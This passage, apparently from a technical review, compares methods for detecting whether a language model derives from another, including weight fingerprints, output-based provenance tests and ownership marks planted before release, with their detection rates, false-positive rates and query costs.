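| Supervised fine-tuning | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Reinforcement learning | 100% | 60% | 100% | 100% |
| Images, audio or video added | 100% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Upcycling | 90% | 0% | 80% | 100% |
| Pruning | 80% | 0% | 40% | 100% |
| Continued pretraining | 50% | 20% | 30% | 100% |
| All 60 pairs | 87% | 30% | 75% | 100% |

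The older methods are weaker than their average performance suggests. On continued pretraining, the standard-deviation method has an AUC of 0.90 but detects only three of the ten models at the strict cut-off. Plain cosine similarity of all the weights detects six of the ten, one more than HuRef, but it detects none of the upcycled models and only one of the pruned ones.

With 90 unrelated pairs, a single false alarm is a rate of 1.1%, so a limit of 1% allows none. Each method's cut-off is therefore just above its highest-scoring unrelated pair, and one unusual pair can change the detection rate a great deal. Finding no false alarms among 90 pairs also doesn't prove that the true rate is below 1%. Even if the pairs were independent, which they aren't because they come from only 20 models, a true rate of 3% would produce no false alarms about one time in 15.

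### Pruning followed by retraining

AWM's narrowest margin was for Llama 3.2 1B, which Meta pruned and retrained. Its Z-score was 12, equivalent to a similarity of about 4%, while the 3-billion-parameter version had a Z-score of 106, or about 30%. Pruning and retraining therefore disturbed the fingerprint more than 5.5 trillion tokens of continued pretraining did in Qwen2.5-Coder.

Pruning alone probably doesn't explain such a large drop. Sheared LLaMA 1.3B, a pruned version of Llama 2 7B in the same benchmark, had a Z-score of 318 before retraining and 298 afterwards. Meta retrained its small models on up to 9 trillion tokens, so much of the drop may come from the retraining.

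Some of the drop may also come from CKA, the similarity measure AWM uses. A full rotation doesn't affect CKA, but when pruning removes some of the dimensions, CKA preserves similarity only approximately. The origin of Llama 3.2 1B is easier to detect by matching hidden units, which is how Zhu and colleagues traced most of its layers to Llama 3.1 8B.

A Z-score of 12 may be weaker evidence than it looks, because the scores of unrelated models may not follow a bell curve. Chen and colleagues used AWM to compare Qwen3-4B with Qwen3-8B and found a similarity of 8.4%, equivalent to a Z-score of about 29 in the original benchmark. They list these as separate sizes in one series, not as a base model and its derivative. If that is right, any cut-off low enough to detect Llama 3.2 1B would wrongly flag this pair. Qwen2.5-Coder scores much higher than both Llama 3.2 1B and the Qwen3 pair.

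### How often do unrelated models look related?

REEF had the worst false-positive problem in the AWM benchmark. Its similarity scores for unrelated models averaged 42% for the smaller models and 47% for the larger ones. Many of these pairs scored above 80%, and some above 95%, so anyone who treated 80% as proof of copying would accuse innocent developers.

This is probably because models trained on similar text represent the same prompts in similar ways. Li and colleagues continued training small models on children's stories or program code, and found that existing fingerprints mostly reflected how similar the training text was and were weaker evidence of lineage. In *From Representations to Computational Trajectories*, Tang, Wu and colleagues (2026) also name high similarity between unrelated models as a weakness of methods like REEF, and propose comparing how the models' computations unfold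 instead.

REEF's false positives depend on which models are compared and perhaps on the set-up. In *Ghost in the Transformer*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026) found a REEF similarity of 0.83 between Mistral 7B and the unrelated Yi 1.5 6B. But in *Spectral Signatures of Large Language Models*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) got only 0.13 to 0.18 when they used 300 questions from a test of truthfulness to compare Llama 2 7B with six unrelated models. An investigator using REEF would need to measure a fresh set of unrelated models with the same prompts.

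The standard-deviation method has a similar problem. Yoon and colleagues found that most correlations between different models were between 0.3 and 0.7. But when Chen and colleagues applied the method to 27 pairs of models from different organisations, 13 scored above 0.8 and the highest reached 0.956. The two papers may not use exactly the same scale, but the AWM benchmark also found only a small gap, with models that had continued pretraining scoring on average 1.2 standard deviations above unrelated ones. A sequence of 28 or 32 numbers doesn't leave much room for unrelated models to differ, especially if developers use similar architectures and training recipes.

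Yoon and colleagues' own evidence on heavy retraining is also limited. They tested four derived models with known origins, three fine-tuned and one upcycled. Their only case with trillions of tokens is Huawei's Pangu model, which can't validate the method because its disputed origin is what they were trying to establish.

HuRef usually gives unrelated models low scores, but Chen and colleagues measured a similarity of 0.38 between Llama 2 7B and DeepSeek's first 7-billion-parameter model, which they class as independent. None of their other 26 unrelated pairs scored above 0.09. Code Llama, a true descendant of Llama 2, has a similarity of only about 0.23, converted from the Z-score in the AWM benchmark. If the two teams ran HuRef in the same way, it would rate the DeepSeek model as more similar to Llama 2 than Code Llama is. The DeepSeek pair also had the highest standard-deviation score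 of the 27, perhaps because the DeepSeek model's design is close to Llama's.

AWM gave that pair a similarity of 0.83%, and the highest similarity among the 27 pairs was 0.84%. This is useful confirmation of AWM's low false-positive rate, because Chen and colleagues were promoting a different method.

### Fingerprints from singular values

GhostSpec, the method in *Ghost in the Transformer*, compares two models by their singular values, which measure how strongly a matrix stretches its inputs. In each layer it multiplies the query matrix by the key matrix and the value matrix by the output matrix, much as HuRef does. It keeps only the largest singular values of each product, rescales them from 0 to 1, and calculates the average squared difference between the two models' values. A small difference gives a similarity close to 1. If the models have different numbers of layers, an alignment algorithm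 finds the best match between their layers that keeps them in order.

Wang and colleagues chose the largest singular values because earlier research found that fine-tuning mostly affects the small ones. In a simpler version of the comparison, Llama 2 7B differed from its fine-tuned descendants by an average of 0.0002 and from unrelated models by 0.0183.

The most heavily retrained model that Wang and colleagues tested was the 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Coder, from a series that Alibaba trained on 5.5 trillion further tokens. It scored 0.87 for similarity to its base model, and Llemma scored 0.95 against Llama 2. These scores are higher than AWM's, but two unrelated models, Llama 2 13B and Qwen1.5 14B, scored 0.78 against each other, only 0.09 below Qwen2.5-Coder's score. They also tuned the cut-off on the same 55 pairs they used to measure accuracy, so the method would probably do worse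 on new pairs.

Zhang and colleagues reran GhostSpec and found a larger overlap between the scores of related and unrelated models. Llama 2 7B had a similarity of 0.94 to the original LLaMA 7B and 0.91 to OpenLLaMA, although neither is its ancestor. A Chinese-language model derived from Llama 2 scored only 0.80, so no cut-off could classify all three pairs correctly.

Their own method, from July 2026, describes the shape of the whole distribution. For each weight matrix W, it calculates the eigenvalues of WᵀW, which are the squares of W's singular values. It then takes the k largest, normally half of them, and calculates

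α = 1 + k ÷ Σ ln(λᵢ ÷ λ₀),

where the sum covers those k eigenvalues and λ₀ is the largest one left out. A low α means that some eigenvalues are much larger than the rest. Multiplying all the weights by the same number changes nothing, because only ratios enter the formula. With seven matrices in each of 32 layers, Llama 2 7B is reduced to 224 values of α. The similarity between two models is the average rank correlation of these values across layers.

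This method assigned 126 of 128 derived models to the correct one of eight base models. That task is easier than deciding whether a suspect descends from a particular model, because the right answer is always on the list. The original LLaMA 7B scored 0.92 against Llama 2 7B, higher than the 0.89 for a copy of Llama 2 with 30% of its weights removed. The method can therefore suggest which known model to examine first, but a high score doesn't show that the suspect inherited that model's weights.

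Llama 3.2 3B, the most heavily retrained model in these tests, scored 0.89 against Llama 3.1 8B after layer matching, while the unrelated Qwen2.5-7B scored 0.77. The matching skipped layers 11, 17, 23 and 29 of the 8B model, the same four that Zhu and colleagues had identified as missing. This agreement is better evidence of inheritance than the score, because an unrelated model would not be expected to produce that pattern.

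*Model-intrinsic, Weight-level, and Training-free Spectral Fingerprinting for Large Language Models* (October 2026) describes another spectral method, which uses only the gate matrices. It reports that the method's scores stay stable under instruction tuning, quantisation and pruning.

### Centred residual signatures

In *Training Leaves Traces*, Thakur and Khoury multiply the matrices that lead into and out of a layer's hidden units to get a square matrix M, which doesn't depend on the order of the units. In the two-unit network described earlier, for example, the product is (3 × 2) + (1 × −4) = 2, whichever unit comes first.

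In trained language models, M has a pattern that also appears in unrelated models: the entries on its diagonal are unusually large, and mostly negative. The researchers think this happens because each block in the network adds a correction to its input instead of replacing it. They remove the shared pattern by subtracting the average diagonal entry from the whole diagonal:

E = M − (tr(M) ÷ d) × I.

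tr(M) is the sum of the diagonal entries, d is the number of rows, and I is the identity matrix, which has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The score is the average cosine similarity between the two models' versions of E, after matching their blocks. In small GPT-2 models, subtracting the shared pattern reduced the similarity between independent models from 0.027 to 0.0015.

Code Llama 7B, with 520 billion tokens of further training, was the most heavily retrained public model in the test. It scored 0.336 against Llama 2, compared with about 0.995 for two lightly fine-tuned models. Its score was still hundreds of times the highest score among seven unrelated models, 0.0004, but seven models are too few to establish a low false-positive rate. By the researchers' formula, a score above those of all n unrelated models gives a p-value of at most 1/(n + 1), which here is 1/8.

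The score also works on rearranged weights. When Thakur and Khoury shuffled the hidden units in derivatives of four public models, the score changed by less than one part in ten million, while plain cosine similarity lost more than 93% of its signal. But both models must have the same number of layers and the same width, so the method can't compare Llama 3.2 1B with its larger ancestor.

The table lists the heaviest retraining for AWM and these three methods. Scores are comparable only within a row, because each method has its own scale.

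| Method | Derived model | Further training | Score against its base | Highest unrelated score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AWM | Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 5.5 trillion tokens | 0.38 | 0.015 |
| AWM | Llama 3.2 1B | Pruned, then up to 9 trillion | 0.04 | 0.015 |
| GhostSpec | Qwen2.5-Coder 14B | 5.5 trillion | 0.87 | 0.78 (0.94 in the rerun) |
| Spectral Signatures | Llama 3.2 3B | Pruned, then up to 9 trillion | 0.89 | 0.92 |
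| Centred residual signatures | Code Llama 7B | 520 billion | 0.34 | 0.0004 |

### What the benchmarks leave untested

Most of the derived models in these benchmarks come from developers who disclosed which base model they used. Researchers need such models to check whether a fingerprint identifies the correct base model. But these developers had no reason to remove evidence of the model's origin, and they wanted to keep most of what the base model had learned. A developer trying to hide a model's origin might choose different training settings and accept more damage to the model, and none of these benchmarks tests that over trillions of tokens.

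Two small experiments tried to remove a fingerprint through training. Wang and colleagues trained a 1-billion-parameter Llama model to change its singular values while still doing its task, and report that it was difficult to make large changes without hurting performance. Thakur and Khoury tried something similar on a tiny network that wasn't a language model. Lowering its fingerprint score to the level of unrelated models reduced its performance by 1.5%, and keeping the score reliably below that level reduced it by 12%. These results suggest that removing a fingerprint hurts performance, but they don't show how much it would hurt a model with billions of parameters.

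The researchers also chose their own benchmarks, and each new method came first on its own. REEF detected only 30% of the derived models in the AWM benchmark at the strict cut-off, but on the 55 pairs in *Ghost in the Transformer* its F1 score, which combines missed derivatives and false alarms, was 0.96 out of 1. The two measures differ in strictness, but the choice of models matters too, since about half of the derived models in the AWM benchmark had been pruned, upcycled or extended to other media.

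The ten continued-pretraining pairs represent only seven separate starts from a base model, because Llemma and both Python models build on Code Llama. All ten of the further-trained models specialise in code or mathematics. It is still unknown how well AWM would detect a general-purpose model after several trillion tokens of broad web text.

Researchers sometimes disagree about how the models in a test set are related. Zeng and colleagues count Mixtral, a mixture of experts from the French company Mistral, as an upcycled descendant of Mistral 7B, but Chen and colleagues list the two as members of one series that differ mainly in size. Both teams found an AWM similarity of about 67% between the two models, far above the level for unrelated models, so Chen and colleagues' label is probably wrong. If so, an accuracy figure based on their list would penalise a method for finding a real relation.

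## Can the origin be found from outputs alone?

An investigator who can only send prompts to a model can often detect its origin. The best evidence comes from a test that uses the order of the base model's training data. It detected one model's origin after 2.3 trillion tokens of further training, with a p-value below 0.0001. But few outsiders can run this test, because few developers publish that order. Other tests don't need the order and can identify the origin of most ordinary fine-tuned models, but nobody has measured how much further training they withstand. Some also fail when the suspect model runs behind a chat interface.

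### Why similar predictions prove little

The obvious approach is to give two models the same text and compare their predictions. Zhu and colleagues compared Llama 2 7B with eight other models this way. Ranked from most to least similar, they were the first LLaMA (unrelated), Vicuna 1.5 (derived), Amber (unrelated), Code Llama (derived), Vicuna 1.1 (unrelated), Orca 2 (derived), Llemma (derived) and OpenLLaMA (unrelated). Any similarity cut-off loose enough to identify Code Llama as derived would also wrongly flag the first LLaMA and Amber.

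Much of the resemblance between unrelated models comes from shared training text. Zhu and colleagues trained two OLMo models from separate random starts, and the two models' predictions were more alike than those of Llama 2 and any of its four derivatives. Further training also makes a derived model's predictions less like its base model's, especially if the new text is mostly program code.

A useful output test therefore has to detect something that unrelated models are unlikely to share, such as the effects of a random shuffle or an unusual set of mistakes.

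### The training-order test

Language models remember recent training text slightly better than older text. A passage becomes much more probable just after the model trains on it, and the effect then fades as training continues. Kuditipudi and colleagues compare this to a palimpsest, a parchment on which traces of erased writing remain under the new. Their test has five steps:

1. Take a random sample of passages from the base model's training data and note when the developer used each one.
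2. Find the logarithm of the probability that the suspect model gives each passage.
3. Subtract the same figure for a reference model known to be unrelated. This removes most of the variation that arises because some passages are easier to predict than others.
4. Calculate the Spearman rank correlation, ρ, between the results and the passages' positions in the training order.
5. Convert the correlation to a p-value, using t = ρ × √((n − 2) ÷ (1 − ρ²)), where n is the number of passages.

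The correlations are tiny, usually between 0.001 and 0.1, but a large sample makes them statistically significant. If the correlation is 0.01, a sample of 100,000 passages gives t = 3.2 and a p-value of about 0.0008. A million passages give t = 10 and a p-value of about 10⁻²³.

The p-value is exact for much the same reason as in the weight test that shuffles hidden units. Developers normally shuffle their training data at random. If the suspect has no connection to the base model's training run, its probabilities contain no information about that shuffle, and every order is equally likely. This holds even if the suspect's developer used the same text. As a check, Kuditipudi and colleagues tested six unrelated models against the training orders of Pythia, and none had a p-value below 0.1.

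They then tested 41 models derived from Pythia or OLMo, two families with published training data. They report in their summary that all but six had p-values of about 10⁻⁸ or less, but their detailed tables list seven exceptions. Three of the seven derive from OLMo and still had p-values below 0.00002, so a larger sample would probably have brought them below 10⁻⁸ as well. A fourth, derived from Pythia, had a p-value of 0.000005.

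The test did not convincingly detect the other three models, the damaged Pythia derivatives described earlier, with p-values of 0.027, 0.33 and 0.64. Their loss had risen enough that they typically gave the correct next token a probability 4 to 13 times lower than their base models did. This suggests that escaping detection makes a model worse, but the loss measures only how well a model predicts general text. One of the three is a finance model, which may still work well for finance.

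Size also matters, because small models memorise less and all three models have 1.4 billion parameters. Even without fine-tuning, Pythia 1.4B had a p-value of 10⁻²³ against its own training order, compared with 10⁻¹⁸⁴ for the 12-billion-parameter version.

The test also exposed an apparent labelling error. One 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model was documented as trained on a deduplicated version of the dataset, but the test gave a p-value of 0.91 for that version's order and 10⁻⁶⁰ for the original's, so the model was almost certainly trained on the original.

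### How much further training can the test withstand?

The longest runs in the study are training by the models' own developers, not fine-tunes by outsiders. Kuditipudi and colleagues took models whose developers had saved or documented an intermediate point, and treated the model at that point as the base and the finished or later model as the suspect.

| Base model | Further training | Tokens queried | p-value |
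|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 6.9B after 70,000 steps | 70,000 steps, about 150 billion tokens | 2.6 million | 2 × 10⁻⁶⁶ |
| OLMo 7B after one pass through its data | 544 billion tokens | 64 million | Below 10⁻¹⁰ |
| OLMo-1.7 7B after one pass through its data | 2.3 trillion tokens | 256 million | Below 10⁻⁴ |

The Pythia run has an extra-training ratio of 1, because the model had as much training after the chosen point as before it, yet the trace was still very clear. For OLMo-1.7, the test needed 100 times as many tokens and gave much weaker evidence. A p-value of 0.0001 is convincing when testing one candidate, but not when searching a whole repository.

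In all three cases, the developer continued training on text from the same collection. It is unclear from these results whether switching to program code or another language would disturb the model's memory of the old text more or less. Outsiders can't repeat the test on Code Llama or Qwen2.5-Coder, because Meta and Alibaba have not published the order of the training data for their base models.

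The owner of a base model can run the test privately, but a sceptical third party needs assurance that the order is genuine. An owner who already had the suspect's probabilities could invent an order to match them. A record of the order made before the dispute would rule this out.

The choice of reference model also strongly affects the result. When Kuditipudi and colleagues tested Pythia 6.9B on 20 million tokens of its own training data, the p-value was 0.21 without a reference model and 0.008 with Llama 3 8B as the reference. With a near-twin trained on almost the same text in a different order, it was 8 × 10⁻²⁰. Most developers don't have a full-size twin of their model, but a small one helps too: a reference with only 410 million parameters gave a p-value of 2.5 × 10⁻⁶.

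### When the investigator has only text

When the investigator has only text from the suspect model, Kuditipudi and colleagues' first method is to look for phrases that the text shares with the training data. They indexed the part of Pythia's data used in the first 100,000 training steps and searched it for sequences of up to eight tokens from the text. If the text has more matches with later training steps than with earlier ones, the suspect model probably derives from Pythia.

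They applied this to text from Pythia 6.9B at step 100,000 and at four later points, the last after 43% more training. The table shows the median p-value from ten trials.

| Further training | 1.28 million tokens of text | 6.4 million | 19.2 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.025 | 0.0020 | 0.00026 |
| 10% | 0.26 | 0.093 | 0.044 |
| 20% | 0.30 | 0.084 | 0.087 |
| 30% | 0.51 | 0.17 | 0.044 |
| 43% | 0.56 | 0.42 | 0.29 |

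After 43% more training, even 19.2 million tokens of output, about as much text as 150 novels, gave no useful evidence of origin. Kuditipudi and colleagues argue that the method withstands substantial fine-tuning, because after 30% more training the p-values still fell as the amount of text grew. But the lowest p-value was 0.044, and using that as the threshold would wrongly flag about one unrelated author in 23. When testers could query the model, the origin of the same family was unmistakable even after 100% more training, so most of the difficulty comes from not being able to choose the prompts.

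The second method needs much less text but is less robust to fine-tuning. The investigator goes back to a late checkpoint of the base model and repeats the last part of its training several times, shuffling the data differently each time. Text from a derived model should be more probable under the original than under these retrained copies. In experiments with tiny models of about 3 million parameters, 320 tokens were enough for a p-value below 0.001. But after fine-tuning the suspect model on as little as 1% of the amount of data used to train the base model, the test lost power even with 32,000 tokens.

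They also tried this method on a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model, using versions that its developers had already trained on different shuffles of the same 50 billion tokens. With 640 tokens of text, the median p-value was 0.0014, but a quarter of the trials gave 0.06 or higher. This was an easy case because nobody had fine-tuned the model that generated the text.

### Tests that don't need the training data

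*Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolic, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) describes a test that gives the suspect and the base model thousands of short prompts and counts how often both produce the same next token. It then checks whether this agreement is unusually high compared with that of known unrelated models. In benchmarks covering over 600 models with up to 4 billion parameters, the test detected 80% to 90% of the derived models, and 90% to 95% of the models it flagged were truly derived. The second figure would be lower if few of the suspects were derived.

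The comparison works only if the unrelated models are similar enough to the base in other respects. Kuditipudi and colleagues applied the method to Pythia 1.4B and a twin trained separately on nearly the same text. The two agreed on 80% of next tokens, while a fine-tune of Pythia agreed with it on only 77%. The ten unrelated comparison models averaged 58%, so the method wrongly identified the twin as derived from Pythia, with a p-value of 0.00001. With better-matched comparison models, 80% would not have looked unusual.

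LLMPrint, from Hu and colleagues, uses prompts designed for one base model. The owner picks 300 pairs of words, each pair from a single category, such as two animals or two colours. For each pair, a program searches for a string of tokens that can be added after an instruction to output a random word, so that the base model is slightly more likely to output one of the two words than the other. The difference has to be slight because a large one might be common to many models. The string also has to make both words much more likely than any others, so that small changes to the model don't bring in a third word. The score is the share of the 300 pairs in which the same word is more likely for both the suspect model and the base model.

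Hu and colleagues set the cut-off by measuring 13 unrelated models and adding 1.64 standard deviations to their average score. If scores followed a bell curve, this would flag 5% of unrelated models. In their main experiments, it flagged between 0% and 1.5%. The method detected 87% to 97% of the fine-tuned derivatives of five base models, depending on the base model and whether token probabilities were available. It also detected 64 of 70 merged models that had Llama 3 8B as one parent.

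Hu and colleagues attribute the misses to damage in the suspect models. This fits Mistral 7B, whose missed derivatives lost an average of about 20 percentage points on the worst of three general benchmarks. But for the other four base models, the average loss was only 5 to 14 points, so some of the missed models were probably still fairly capable.

The prompts also have to stay secret. LLMPrint detected none of the Llama 3 derivatives that Hu and colleagues trained to answer the known prompts differently, but it still detected 97% of those trained using only a general description of the method. An investigator who publishes the prompts to prove a case may be unable to use them again.

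Qiu and colleagues' method compares many candidate ancestors at once and returns a set of likely ones. It measures how much each candidate's next tokens, or the meanings of its answers, differ from the suspect model's over up to 100,000 prompts. If the closest candidate is significantly closer than the group as a whole, the method adds it to the set and repeats the comparison with the rest. It stops when no remaining candidate stands out. It estimates how large a gap chance would produce by shuffling the candidates' distances separately for each prompt.

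The method guarantees that, with enough prompts, the set includes every true ancestor at least 95% of the time. This limits missed ancestors but not false accusations. The calculation assumes that all the remaining candidates are equally close to the suspect, but unrelated models may not be. A twin like the one in the Pythia example could be closer than the rest without being an ancestor. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that larger pools are more likely to contain such models, although the method still returned close to the right number of ancestors on average in pools of up to 100 candidates.

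*STEMMA* (Zhang, Safronov and Martin, July 2026) introduced a method, Stemma, that looks for mistakes a suspect model shares with a base model. The name comes from the study of manuscripts, in which scholars trace copies through the variants they inherited. The investigator gives the base model 3,000 multiple-choice questions, each with the options in four different orders, and keeps the 40 most useful. On these, the base model picks the same wrong answer with some confidence in most of the orders, and an unrelated model rarely picks it. The suspect then answers the 40 questions in all four orders, and its score is the share of those 160 answers that repeat the base model's mistake.

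Carefully chosen questions distinguish related models from unrelated ones much better than random questions do. On 40 random questions, Qwen2.5-7B chose the same answer as its instruction-tuned version 32 times and the same answer as the unrelated Qwen3-1.7B 21 times. On 40 selected questions, the figures were 39 and 10.

Zhang and colleagues tested Stemma on 770 pairs drawn from 56 public models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters. It had an AUC of 0.967 and detected 88% of the related pairs at a false-positive rate of 1%. The models include the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder 7B, which had 5.5 trillion tokens of further training. That model appears in two of the 98 related pairs, but the paper doesn't report whether either was among the 12 that Stemma missed.

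| Method | What it compares | Heaviest changes tested | Derived models detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model provenance testing | Next tokens | Standard fine-tuning and similar changes | 80–90% | 5–10% of flagged models |
| LLMPrint | 300 slight preferences between words | Popular fine-tunes, quantised copies and merges | 87–97% of fine-tunes, 81–98% of quantised copies | 0–1.5% of unrelated models |
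| Provenance sets | Next tokens or meanings, relative to other candidates | "Lighter customizations", over up to three generations | Every ancestor, in at least 95% of trials | About 0.1 extra models per set, with two ancestors among 50 candidates |
| Stemma | Shared wrong answers | Fine-tunes, merges and quantised copies, including Qwen2.5-Coder | 88% of related pairs | 1% of unrelated pairs |

None of these four studies reports how detection changes with the number of further training tokens. Most of their fine-tuned models from Hugging Face were probably trained only briefly, since long runs are expensive. Their detection rates therefore apply to ordinary fine-tuning and can't be extrapolated to training on trillions of tokens.

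### Chat formats, system prompts and sampling

Before a website passes a user's message to a model, its software usually adds markers that separate the user's words from the model's, and often a system prompt, which is a hidden instruction such as "You are a helpful assistant." Developers usually train base models to continue plain text without these additions, so the base and the suspect may effectively receive different prompts.

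Zhang and colleagues measured the effect by running several methods in three settings. In the first, they gave every model plain text, and in the second, they gave each model its usual format, which was a chat format for most suspect models. In the third, they ran chat models with different system prompts, role-play instructions (including one to imitate Stephen Hawking), requests to reason step by step, extra documents in the prompt, and different sampling settings, which control how randomly each token is chosen. The table shows the AUC for each setting, with the share of related pairs detected at a 1% false-positive rate in brackets.

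| Method | Plain text | Usual formats | Varied system prompts and settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model provenance testing | 0.988 (82%) | 0.556 (19%) | 0.570 (23%) |
| LLMPrint | 0.625 (8%) | 0.516 (7%) | 0.551 (0%) |
| Stemma | 0.965 (90%) | 0.967 (88%) | 0.995 (94%) |

Counting matching next tokens worked very well with plain text, where its AUC was higher than Stemma's, but it was barely better than guessing with the usual formats. A chat format changes what a model is likely to write first, even when its knowledge and mistakes stay the same. Stemma avoids this problem by recording only which option the model chose.

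The experiment in the last column included only base models and standard instruction-tuned models as suspects, without the merges, quantised copies and specialised fine-tunes of the main benchmark. Stemma's higher scores there therefore don't mean that varied settings make detection easier.

Zhang and colleagues' results for LLMPrint conflict with those of Hu and colleagues, who reported AUCs of 0.94 to 0.99. To save time, Zhang and colleagues used 100 word pairs instead of 300 and a fifth as many search steps for each prompt. When Hu and colleagues cut the search steps by the same amount, LLMPrint still detected 91% of Llama 3's fine-tuned derivatives, so fewer steps alone probably don't explain the difference. The chat format can't fully explain it either, because LLMPrint also did poorly with plain text. An independent group would need to rerun both methods on the same models to settle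 this.

### Hidden probabilities

LLMPrint needs little of the probability information that some services return. When Hu and colleagues gave it probabilities for only the 20 most likely tokens, it detected 96% of Llama 3's fine-tuned derivatives, the same share as with all the probabilities. Without any probabilities, an investigator can repeat each prompt 100 times and count how often each word appears. This method detected 94% of the derivatives, but with 200 repetitions the false-positive rate rose to 9.3%.

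The training-order test can also work without probabilities. The investigator sends the first 16 tokens of a training passage and checks whether the model's next token matches the original. Kuditipudi and colleagues did this for 3 million passages from OLMo's training data. One answer per passage gave a p-value of 0.00016, and four gave 0.0000006. They used the unmodified OLMo 7B, so it is unclear how well the test works after further training.

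Kim and Lee, in *What Can Passive API Access Verify About Model Provenance?*, looked for the least information a service would have to provide for an auditor to screen for descendants of a known model. They found that one log-probability per returned token is enough, even if the auditor can't choose the prompts. Across 182 variants in six families, the AUC was between 0.85 and 1.00 when the unrelated models came from the same family as the base. But the signal was not enough to identify which descendant the service was running or to reconstruct a family tree, so Kim and Lee recommend it for screening and not as proof.

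### Inheritance or imitation?

A positive output test doesn't necessarily mean that the suspect inherited the base model's weights. The training-order test's null hypothesis is that the suspect is independent of the base model's training run. A student model trained on the base model's answers is not independent in that sense, even if its weights started out random. Kuditipudi and colleagues did not test whether enough of the training order would pass through those answers to be detectable.

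Shared mistakes could also spread through imitation. The distilled models in Stemma's benchmark don't resolve this, because they all started from the base model's weights and then trained on another model's answers. To distinguish copied weights from distillation, an investigator still needs the suspect model's weights or its developer's records. A model that gives the name of another company's product as its own leaves the same ambiguity, since it may have learned the name from training text. An owner can plant a mark in a model before release, but that doesn't help with models that are already public.

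### What the queries cost

Kuditipudi and colleagues estimate that 64 million tokens are typically enough for the training-order test to reach a p-value below 0.001. They estimate that this would cost $179 at OpenAI's May 2025 prices for GPT-4.1 mini. They assume that the investigator divides the text into 8 million passages of eight tokens and asks for one token at a time, which takes 56 million requests. At 100 requests a second, that would take six and a half days, though a service's rate limits might not allow that speed. The 256 million tokens used for OLMo-1.7 would cost about $720 and take nearly four weeks.

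The other tests need far fewer requests. LLMPrint takes 300 if the service returns probabilities and 30,000 if it doesn't, and provenance sets take up to 100,000. With prompts of 20 to 40 tokens, each of these would cost about a dollar or less at the same prices. Stemma's final check takes 160 requests, plus up to 600 to find a question format that the suspect model answers reliably. Preparing LLMPrint's prompts costs more because it takes about 60 GPU-hours on an older workstation card for Llama 3 8B, but the owner does this only once for each base model.

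Even with the most expensive of these tests, detecting a model's origin after further training costs far less than the training itself. At the speed and rental price used earlier, training a 7-billion-parameter model on another 2.3 trillion tokens would cost about $186,000, roughly 260 times as much as the queries that detected OLMo-1.7's origin.

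## Do marks planted before release survive fine-tuning?

Planted marks often survive a short fine-tune, but results differ widely between designs, and sometimes between teams testing the same design. The largest of the main tests used about 100 million tokens of further training, compared with the hundreds of billions in a continued pretraining run.

An owner can plant a mark by training the model to give fixed answers to secret prompts, or by biasing its writing slightly towards certain words. Researchers often call these marks fingerprints too. Most of the studies fine-tuned their marked models on Alpaca, a public set of 52,000 instructions with answers. The studies rarely give token counts, but at an assumed 100 tokens per example, one pass through Alpaca is about 5 million tokens.

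### Secret questions with fixed answers

Russinovich, Cai and Salem (2026), in *Hey, That's My Model! Introducing Chain & Hash, an LLM Fingerprinting Technique*, describe a mark that also makes false ownership claims harder. The owner writes ten questions and a list of 256 short answers, such as "Sure" and "Without a doubt". A hash function, which turns any input into an unpredictable number, then picks the answer to each question:

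answer number = hash(this question, all ten questions, the answer list) mod 256.

The owner trains the model to give these answers before releasing it. To claim a suspect model later, the owner reveals the questions and the list so anyone can recompute the answers. The claim succeeds if the model gives at least two of the ten required answers. Unmarked models gave a required answer less than once in 1,000 tries, so one round of ten questions has a false-positive rate of about 1 in 22,000.

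The hash prevents a false claimant from writing questions to fit answers the model already gives, because changing any question changes all ten answers. Russinovich and colleagues put the chance of guessing all ten at 1 in 256¹⁰. But their rule requires only two correct answers. At their false-positive rate, someone who tried 22,000 sets of questions could expect to find one that an unmarked model passes by luck. A record of the questions dated before the release would rule this out.

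The researchers fine-tuned a marked Llama 3 8B on Alpaca for three passes, then on about 100,000 medical conversations for three more. If the conversations average 250 tokens, the total is about 90 million tokens. After Alpaca alone, reaching a 99% chance of two correct answers took between 1 and 270 attempts, depending on the question type and system prompt. After the medical conversations as well, it took at most 35, so more training doesn't always weaken a mark.

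Repeated attempts also give an unmarked model more chances to pass. If each attempt is one question and an unmarked model answers correctly once in 1,000 tries, it would pass within 270 attempts about 3% of the time. The mark had little effect on quality. Most benchmark scores changed by less than 2%, and the largest drop was 6%, on school mathematics.

*EverTracer* (Xu, Han and Xing, 2025), which introduces a rival method, reports a very different result. Chain & Hash scored 0% on all four models after each of three light fine-tunes. Russinovich and colleagues measured success differently, allowing repeated attempts, and may also have planted the marks differently. They surround each question with random tokens during training, and report that this makes the mark much more durable.

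### Planting thousands of marks

Nasery, Hayase and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models*, planted 24,576 marks in Llama-3.1-8B with little loss of benchmark performance. They did this by choosing answers that are unusual but still make sense. One of their prompts ends "they play a vital role", and the marked model continues with "as" instead of the more obvious "in". The method ranks possible next tokens by probability, skips the top ones that together account for 80% of the probability, and picks the answer at random from the next three.

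More than 60% of 8,192 marks remained after two passes of fine-tuning on Alpaca, or about 10 million tokens. The table shows a smaller experiment with 1,024 marks. The protective measures keep the marked model close to the original by averaging the two models' weights and mixing text generated by the original into the training data.

| Planted answer | Protective measures | Benchmark score | Marks left after Alpaca |
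|---|---|---|---|
| Random token | No | 43.5 | 40% |
| Random token | Yes | 55.8 | 9% |
| Unusual but sensible token | No | 58.0 | 97% |
| Unusual but sensible token | Yes | 61.1 | 77% |

Sensible answers improved both quality and durability, but the protective measures improved quality at the expense of durability.

The owner doesn't need every mark to survive. Because the method picks each answer secretly from three candidates, an unmarked model should match at most a third of them on average. If the owner tests M marks and m match, the false-positive rate is at most

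e^(−2(m − M/3)² ÷ M).

For 60 matches out of 100, that is less than one in a million.

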